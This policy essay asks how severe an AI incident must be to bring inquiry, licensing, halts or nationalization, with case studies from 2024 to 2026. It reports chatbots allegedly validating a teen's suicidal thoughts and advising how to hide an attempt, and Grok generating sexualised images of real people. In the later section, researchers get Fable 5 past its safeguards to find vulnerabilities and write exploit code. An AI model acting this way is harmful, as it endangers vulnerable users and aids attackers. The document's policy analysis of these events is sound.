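# How large an AI incident would have to be to bring a halt, licensing or nationalization

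## What would count as a halt, licensing or nationalization of AI?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, contributes to, or nearly causes harm. Governments' responses can range from opening an inquiry to taking over the company concerned. Many people who work on AI policy expect the strongest measures to come only after a serious incident, and some plan around that expectation. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay in favour of an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, argues against waiting for an incident, because one that produces an adequate response may never come. Both positions depend on a guess, which few of their holders state, about how much harm the incident would have to do, how many people would have to see it, and how clearly AI would have to be at fault.

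How large an AI incident would have to be depends on the response and the technology in question. A few deaths might be enough for a parliamentary hearing but nowhere near enough for a state takeover. Most proposals for strong controls concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

### Six steps of government response

Government responses to a dangerous technology form a rough scale, and every step on it has a precedent outside AI. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a wiki page on the history of other technologies, collects many of these precedents, though its author admits to reading some of the sources only lightly. The political scientist Thomas Birkland discusses the two precedents that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019).

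| Step | What the government does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inquiry | Investigates and reports, without binding anyone | The US commission on the September 11 attacks |
| 2. Duty to report or disclose | Makes those in charge of a technology reveal its risks or accidents | The 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed Chernobyl |
| 3. Suspension of one product | Takes one product out of use while its rivals carry on | The grounding of the DC-10 airliner in the US for about five weeks in 1979, after a crash in Chicago |
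| 4. Licensing | Forbids building or releasing a product until an authority has approved it | The boards that must approve research on human subjects at federally funded US institutions, which followed the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study |
| 5. Halt to a whole class | Stops the release, use or development of every product of a kind | Japan's shutdown of all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 |
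| 6. Nationalization | Takes ownership or direct operational control of a company, an industry or a function | The Transportation Security Administration, which took over passenger screening at US airports after September 11 |

Governments do not take these steps in order. After September 11, Congress rewrote criminal law and set up the Department of Homeland Security before the commission of inquiry, which began more than a year after the attacks, had got far with its work.

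Licensing and halts can also exist in practice without a law that names them. Licensing is de facto when companies need prior approval in practice, although no statute requires it. According to AI Impacts, national bans on genetically modified crops added up to a de facto moratorium across the European Union. A company's own decision to stop is instead a voluntary pause, which the company can end at any time.

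### Release, development and duration

A halt to release keeps a product from customers, while a halt to development stops people from making it. For most consumer goods the difference hardly matters, since a firm has little reason to build what it cannot sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. Risto Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that the European Commission has had the power since August 2, 2026 to demand the removal of a general-purpose model from the market. Removal does not by itself stop the developer from training a successor. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls for a halt that would also stop that training, which is a much larger demand.

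The response to COVID-19 hints at how large an AI incident might have to be, because it shows that millions of deaths can leave the development of a technology almost unchanged for years when people disagree about the cause. One hypothesis traces the virus to a laboratory in Wuhan, and some campaigners responded by trying to ban gain-of-function research, which deliberately makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. AI Impacts had found no significant change in policy by the end of 2023, and the US government suspended its own funding for such experiments only in May 2025. The disputed origin makes this a poor test of what a proven laboratory disaster would do.

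Duration matters as much as reach. After Fukushima, Japan shut all its reactors and later restarted some, while Germany, which had suffered no accident, decided to close its reactors permanently, and both count as a halt to a whole class of technology. An official can often issue a temporary order under existing powers and withdraw it quietly, but a permanent rule usually needs a legislature, and therefore a coalition that holds together after the shock has worn off. An incident large enough to prompt a temporary order may therefore be much too small to produce a permanent rule.

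### Casualties, visibility and attribution

Three properties of an incident bear on the response. One is the casualty count, the number of people the incident kills or injures. It includes injuries because deaths alone would understate some of the most consequential cases, such as thalidomide, the drug whose best-known victims were children who survived with malformed limbs. In disaster policy research, *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) likewise lists injuries, deaths and property damage together as the harms that give an event its force, and treats the number of people in the affected area or group as a separate measure of scope.

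Some events need a different unit. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, it damaged water, coast and wildlife, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Cyberattacks, too, are better measured by money or disruption. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the operator stopped the flow. The attack caused no physical damage, but it led to queues at petrol stations, panic buying and the direct involvement of the White House. An attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and drew little attention outside the security profession. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* infers from these two attacks that disruption to daily life moves people more than technical sophistication or physical damage does. This is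 plausible, but Americans would in any case notice a fuel shortage at home more readily than a blackout in Ukraine.

Visibility is how widely and vividly an event is seen, whether by the public or only by decision-makers. An event with fewer casualties can be much more visible than one with more. Birkland repeats the political scientist John Kingdon's example of an airliner crash, which draws far more attention than a larger number of deaths in scattered car accidents because the harm happens in one place at one time. An event may also be vivid to a few officials with security clearances and unknown to everyone else.

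Attribution is the public and official finding that a particular technology and a particular maker caused the harm. The finding does not have to be correct. Mad cow disease, which spread from British cattle to humans in the 1990s, had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but AI Impacts lists it among the events that turned Europe against genetically modified crops. Opposition to these crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999.

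The time from an event to the binding government response that followed it is the lag.

### Warning shots and policy windows

People who write about AI risk use the term "warning shot" loosely for the kind of incident they expect to change policy. EA Forum's *Warning shot* limits the term to a global catastrophe that makes people more careful about later ones. That definition is too narrow for most discussions of AI policy, where it means an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible to the public or officials.

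The wider sense has a problem too, because the same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who already fear advanced AI will see warnings in events that leave sceptics unmoved, so it proves little to say that a warning shot would change minds. The solution is to describe events by features that both sides can check, such as the number of injured or the finding of an official investigation, and then see what governments did.

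Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in American health and transport policy, describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem for government to address. In the policy stream, specialists work out remedies, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Large change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready remedy and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon calls people who use the window to attach their preferred remedy to the problem of the day "policy entrepreneurs".

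*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that distinguishes two windows of opportunity, one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. Adoption depends heavily on veto powers and party numbers, so a disaster can dominate a legislature's attention and still produce no law.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it added political urgency to a problem that had already been recognised in the EU and a remedy that had already been drafted. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not, but the draft did not deal well with a single model underlying thousands of applications. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and others pointed out this gap in a public consultation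 that August, according to Uuk, who works at the institute. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

Uuk has a stake in his account, which credits his own side with the early warnings, and other evidence complicates it. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, the German institute where Anne Goldmann works, reports on a study she did with Sandra Plümer of the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. They found that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT appeared. The two accounts are compatible if the launch raised the priority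 of a remedy that fitted what the Parliament already believed, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind.

The outcome was also modest and slow. Providers of general-purpose models must document their systems, and those with the most capable models must also test them and report serious incidents. These requirements put the law mainly at the second step of the scale, though it includes a reserve power to impose the third. The duties took effect in August 2025, a lag of two years and eight months, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

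### Birkland on focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three kinds of jolt that move a problem up the agenda: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. ChatGPT's launch might qualify as the second. In *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland kept only the first and defined it so that researchers could measure it. In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm is or could be concentrated on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

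An AI incident can easily fail to meet that last condition. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic caught attackers using its coding agent to carry out most of a cyber operation autonomously, so the company knew about the incident before the public did.

Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. He collected figures on deaths, property damage and the number of people affected, then measured how much the agenda grew, typically over the two years after the event. Many disasters changed it very little. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, add that a single event seldom opens a policy window and that experience with a problem usually has to accumulate first. They also found that COVID-19, despite its effect on Congress and the press, did not behave like a focusing event, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something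 like it. AI harms that accumulate case by case may follow the pandemic's pattern more closely than an earthquake's.

In the 2019 paper, Birkland revised his own theory. He had assumed that a disaster makes its causes clearer and so narrows the debate about what to do. The September 11 hijackers had carried weapons past airport checkpoints and entered cockpits through unlocked doors, and Congress addressed both problems. But the attacks also revived many older proposals on aviation security, and the USA Patriot Act, passed within weeks, consisted largely of criminal-justice measures that the political right had wanted for years. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress enacted harsher penalties and funded school security, because these measures were within its powers and offended few people.

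On this evidence, governments tend to respond to a disaster with a remedy that is already drafted, lawful and politically easy. The same AI incident could lead to licensing in a country that already has a bill and a regulator, and to an inquiry in a country with neither.

### Limits of the evidence

Any estimate of how large an incident each step would require rests on a handful of cases, because there are few whole-industry halts or takeovers to study. Birkland concedes that researchers favour fields prone to disaster and so may be selecting cases by their outcome, which makes events look more influential than they are. Kingdon's terms are also loose enough that a sympathetic analyst can find a "window" behind almost any law after the fact. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis cite a review of more than 300 articles which concluded that analysts share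 his vocabulary but not his definitions.

Establishing that an incident caused a change is the harder problem. An event can set off a change that was coming anyway, as Three Mile Island did for an American nuclear industry already in decline. The Exxon Valdez spill ended years of deadlock in Congress. In such cases the size of the accident reflects how much of a push was needed at that moment, and the same accident ten years earlier might have changed nothing. Birkland suggests that events which become frequent may stop focusing attention, so the size needed can also rise with repetition.

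## Which deaths and abuses linked to AI changed the law from 2024 to 2026?

Most AI incidents leave the law as it was. The AI Incident Database, a public register, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia's *The Risks*, an online overview of AI harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists a $25.6 million fraud and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code among recent high-profile harms, and neither led to a statute of its own. The cases below are among the best known of the period, so they overstate how often a harm brings any response.

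Several governments responded with rules on how a product must behave or how people may use it. These conduct rules are stricter than a duty to disclose but leave the product on sale, so they belong between the second and third steps of the scale. The lags below end on the day a measure took effect.

### Suicides of teenagers after long chatbot use

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, where users chat with AI characters. The death drew little public attention until October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She alleged that the service's addictive design had drawn her son in and that the chatbot had urged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

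California state senator Steve Padilla took up the case in 2025 with SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

A second death became public while the bill was still before the legislature. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died on April 11, 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They alleged that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and told him how to hide evidence of a failed attempt, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including wrongful death and defective product design. Padilla wrote to every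 member of the legislature about the case. Just over two weeks after the parents sued, both chambers had passed SB 243, by votes of 59 to 1 and 33 to 3, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to publish its details. An operator who knows that a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law is at the second step of the scale, with some conduct rules added. It took effect on January 1, 2026, 22 months after Setzer's death and less than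 nine months after Raine's. The shorter interval is a misleading measure of how quickly legislators responded, because the remedy was already drafted when Raine's parents sued.

No court had found either company responsible when California acted. Garcia's case ended without a finding because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026 and the judge dismissed it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. OpenAI contests the Raines' claims. Legislators therefore acted on allegations, but the allegations came with chat transcripts that identify the product and record its output. Most product-injury cases begin with evidence that is harder for a layperson to read.

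The legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours. For many products, that would have amounted to a suspension for everyone under 18. Newsom objected that the bill was so broad it might keep minors from using such tools at all. The same two deaths, under the same governor, were enough to bring about warnings and protocols but not a ban.

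The federal response that autumn went no further than an inquiry. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's parent company. The FTC (2025) issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders required the companies to answer but not to change any product.

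Character.AI went further than any of these measures required. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, and limit them to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). The company's statement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, and about 10% of its 20 million users were affected, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The pause was voluntary, but it suggests that lawsuits and official questions can lead a company to withdraw a product from a group of users before a legislature is willing to require it.

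Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). SB 1119, which built on the measure's framework, became Adam's Law, named after Raine. It passed the two chambers by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

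Adam's Law comes closer to licensing than any other measure that followed a death linked to a chatbot. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that an operator who admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must later submit to independent audits. But the operator does the assessment itself, and no authority has to approve it before release. The law's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, but the law regulates only the product that children use, not the training of the model behind it. Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027, almost 27 months after Raine's death.

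New York followed on October 28, 2026 with a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features, including claims to have emotions, when a companion chatbot talks to a child. If the state's attorney general sues over a violation, the penalties can include shutting the chatbot down, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The state can therefore take the third step, but only through a lawsuit.

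State officials have meanwhile used existing laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight states jointly sued the company in October under their consumer protection laws. Families also continue to sue. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The families' cases were still before a San Francisco court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A verdict for the families would officially attribute a death to AI, which the Setzer settlement did not do.

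### Sexual deepfakes

In late January 2024, users of the social network X spread sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it, and the company blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. There was one victim and no physical injury, but few AI harms have been so visible. Within a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue the people who made or shared them. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not take it up.

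The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law that passed, owed more to little-known victims than to Swift. In the autumn of 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned with their mothers for a federal law, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. Melania Trump took up the cause in 2025. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, 16 months after the Swift images spread.

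The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Campaigners against "revenge porn" had sought a federal crime like this for about a decade before deepfakes strengthened their case. The act puts new duties on people who post the images and platforms that host them, but not on companies that build image generators, unless they also run such a platform.

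In late December 2025, about two years after the Swift images, users of X found that the network's built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results in public replies. Elon Musk's company xAI was both generating the images and publishing them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed within the week. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X.

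The blocks were a third-step response and came about two weeks after the practice became widespread, even though nobody had died. Anyone could watch Grok make the images, so it was easy to tell which product was responsible. The three governments could also block an online service without a new law, and a foreign chatbot had few defenders at home. They left rival chatbots alone and restored access to Grok within weeks, once the company had promised safeguards. The episode shows that a state can quickly halt a product over a sexual abuse scandal, but not that it would keep the product off the market or do the same to a company its own economy depended on.

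### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their votes for November. State officials estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Recipients complained at once, and the press had the recording within a day. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who admitted commissioning them. Biden won the primary easily, and nobody showed that the calls had changed the result.

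The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls in the United States, responded 18 days after the robocalls, on February 8. It ruled unanimously, with immediate effect, that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers who use one generally need the recipient's prior consent. The commission could act this quickly because the necessary law already existed and it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. It later fined Kramer $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

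The ruling is a conduct rule on one use of a technology. It does not restrict the sale of voice-cloning software or fake recordings that spread online instead of by telephone. Its speed is good evidence that a small harm clearly traced to its source can bring a binding response when authorities already have the legal power to act.

### Attacks whose perpetrators had used chatbots

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as explosives in the vehicle went off. The blast slightly injured seven people. Within a week, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given publicly available information along with warnings. In May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators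 said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

Wei and Heim include attacks of this kind among the harms to which general-purpose models contributed, but neither attack led to a binding rule on chatbots. Few people other than the attackers were killed or injured. The link to the chatbot was also weaker than in the suicide cases, because both men had formed their own plans and could have found similar information with a search engine. Before responding, a government would have had to show what the chatbot added.

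On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them children at the local secondary school, before committing suicide. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had discussed alerting the police, but the company decided against it. The complaint against OpenAI was mainly about its failure to report the attacker, and much less about anything ChatGPT had taught the attacker.

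Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and the company voluntarily agreed to refer more cases to the police. Families of victims sued. A summons is at most the first step on the scale. In the weeks that followed, the eight deaths led to a weaker government response than two suicides had in California, where a bill was already before the legislature when the second family sued.

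### Military strikes where AI-aided targeting was alleged

The largest death tolls associated with AI in these years come from war. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No one knows how many of the deaths in Gaza would not have happened without Lavender.

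A similar dispute followed a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. Iranian officials said more than 150 people had died, most of them pupils. Members of the US Congress asked whether AI had helped select the target. Early accounts of the military's inquiry pointed to outdated information about the site.

Neither allegation produced a binding limit on AI in targeting. Attribution was contested in both cases, and the evidence was secret. The government that would have had to impose a limit was at war and using the system itself. EU lawmakers had already exempted systems used exclusively for military purposes from the AI Act. These cases are weak evidence of how a government would treat a civilian company whose model had killed as many people, but they do show that a high death toll is not enough by itself to bring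 a binding limit.

### Driverless cars and the effect of a permit

California's treatment of driverless cars is the clearest example of a government stopping an AI product over a small harm. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

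California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, 22 days after the accident. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the company had not at first told it about the dragging. Cruise denied withholding the footage. Two days later, it voluntarily stopped its driverless cars across the country. Waymo, its main rival, kept its permits and continued to carry passengers, so the suspension is a clear example of a third-step response.

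On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. The state acted over these incidents even though Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles had found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to a November report in *Fortune*.

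A smaller incident can bring a halt when a product needs a permit that officials can withdraw. Most products stay on sale until a legislature, a court or a regulator finds grounds to stop them. In California, a driverless car may carry the public only while its permit is in force, and the department can suspend the permit at once if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. Officials do not need to draft a bill or win a lawsuit first, and the company must justify getting its permit back.

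The permit also makes attribution quicker. Holders must report collisions, and a company that depends on the regulator's goodwill has strong reasons to share video and data. The order can be narrow, as when Waymo was barred from freeways but could still drive on city streets, and the department can lift it later. An official who acts too early therefore risks a dispute with one company, which is a much smaller risk than voting for a permanent ban.

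Tesla's Autopilot needed no such permit, and regulators responded more slowly and mildly to its fatal crashes than to the one injury in San Francisco. Autopilot steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes, and eventually identified at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings through a software update.

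The comparison is imperfect because drivers share the blame when they misuse Autopilot, while a driverless car has no driver to blame. Cruise's dispute with the department over the video made its position worse, and the department might have penalized it less for the same injury if it had been fully candid. States also tend to require permits for things they already regard as dangerous, so the concern that led to the permit may partly explain the speed of the response.

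Regulators also have an advantage whenever they already hold the power to act, and a permit system is only the strongest form of that power. The robocall ruling and the blocks on Grok relied on existing powers without any permit system. The European Commission's new power to order a general-purpose model off the market could be used the same way. American states had no comparable power over chatbots when Setzer and Raine died.

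### Harms and responses compared

| Case | Victims | How firmly AI was blamed | Government response | Step | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | One pedestrian seriously injured | Firmly for the dragging; a human driver caused the first impact | California suspended driverless permits | 3 | 22 days |
| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | Thousands of voters deceived | Firmly; the organiser confessed | Ruling that AI voices fall under the robocall law | Between 2 and 3 | 18 days |
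| Taylor Swift and school deepfakes, 2023–24 | One celebrity and a number of schoolgirls | Firmly, though blame fell on users and platforms | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Between 2 and 3 | 16 months from the Swift images |
| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | One boy dead | Alleged in a suit that was settled | SB 243 | 2, with conduct rules | 22 months |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | One boy dead | Alleged in a suit still in court | Adam's Law | 2, with conduct rules | Almost 27 months |
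| Las Vegas and Palm Springs, 2025 | Both attackers dead, 11 people injured | Weakly; chatbots supplied information | No binding rule | None | None |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Women and children in up to millions of images | Firmly; the chatbot posted in public | Temporary blocks in three countries | 3 | About two weeks |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Eight people killed | Disputed; OpenAI had not warned police | Ministerial summons | 1 at most | No binding response in the first weeks |
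| Strikes in Gaza and Iran, 2023–26 | Many killed; AI's share unknown | Alleged, and denied or unproven | No binding limit on targeting | None | None |
| Waymo, 2026 | None reported | Firmly | California barred driverless cars from freeways | 3, in part | Not comparable |

The number of deaths doesn't predict the response in these cases. The deadliest events led to the smallest response, and two of the three product suspensions followed incidents with no death or physical injury. The speed of the response depended mostly on whether officials already had the legal power to act. Those who did acted within about three weeks, while new statutes took from 16 months to more than two years to take effect. Suspensions came only when blame was firmly established, but plausible allegations backed by transcripts were enough for a conduct rule.

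Every binding response targeted the product or practice that caused the harm. No government responded to these cases by halting the development of frontier models or requiring approval before a company could build or release one. Frontier developers did acquire some duties in the same years, mainly at the second step. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting rules for general-purpose AI, but these general schemes did not depend on any of the deaths above. The federal restrictions on model releases in 2026 and the responses to break-ins by AI agents also had other origins.

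Legislators may have passed nothing stronger because the harms were too small, since no civilian incident among them killed more than eight people. If so, a larger disaster could still bring licensing or a halt. Or they may have kept the laws narrow because they match remedies to harms. When a chatbot endangers children, they write a law about chatbots and children, and a hundred such deaths might bring a stricter version of the same law. The cases from 2024 to 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because none of them combined mass casualties with firm blame on a frontier model.

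## Why did Washington start controlling the release of AI models when nobody had died?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market worldwide and had OpenAI limit the first release of its newest models. No government had gone as far against an AI company over the deaths linked to chatbots. Officials acted because of what the models could do to computer systems. Nobody had died, and Anthropic knew of no harm from the flaw that prompted the order against it.

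### Mythos and the banks

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw, 27 years old, was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

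On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the heads of five systemically important banks attended. Bessent also raised the risk to the financial sector with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Wiles helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting, Axios reported.

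Few members of the public saw what Mythos could do, but the people with the power to respond did. The danger was also easy to attribute, because the maker had announced it and supplied the evidence. In most of the chatbot cases, by contrast, families had to allege in court what a company's product had done.

### The June executive order

The White House was ready to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On June 2, President Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the period to 30 days.

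Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and choose those partners together with the government. All of this is voluntary, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

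Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order set up the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. According to another analysis, on the legal site Just Security, the president could not lawfully have made it mandatory alone. A permit requirement needs either an existing statutory power, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

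The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves government departments' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department used such authority ten days after the signing.

### How an export control became a halt

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against hacking requests, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

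After the government learned of the Amazon report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 requiring it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

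The department didn't need a new law because it was using its powers over exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. The department's rules also treat releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The department can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comment.

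The department had sent such letters before, mainly to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). The department could therefore act alone within days.

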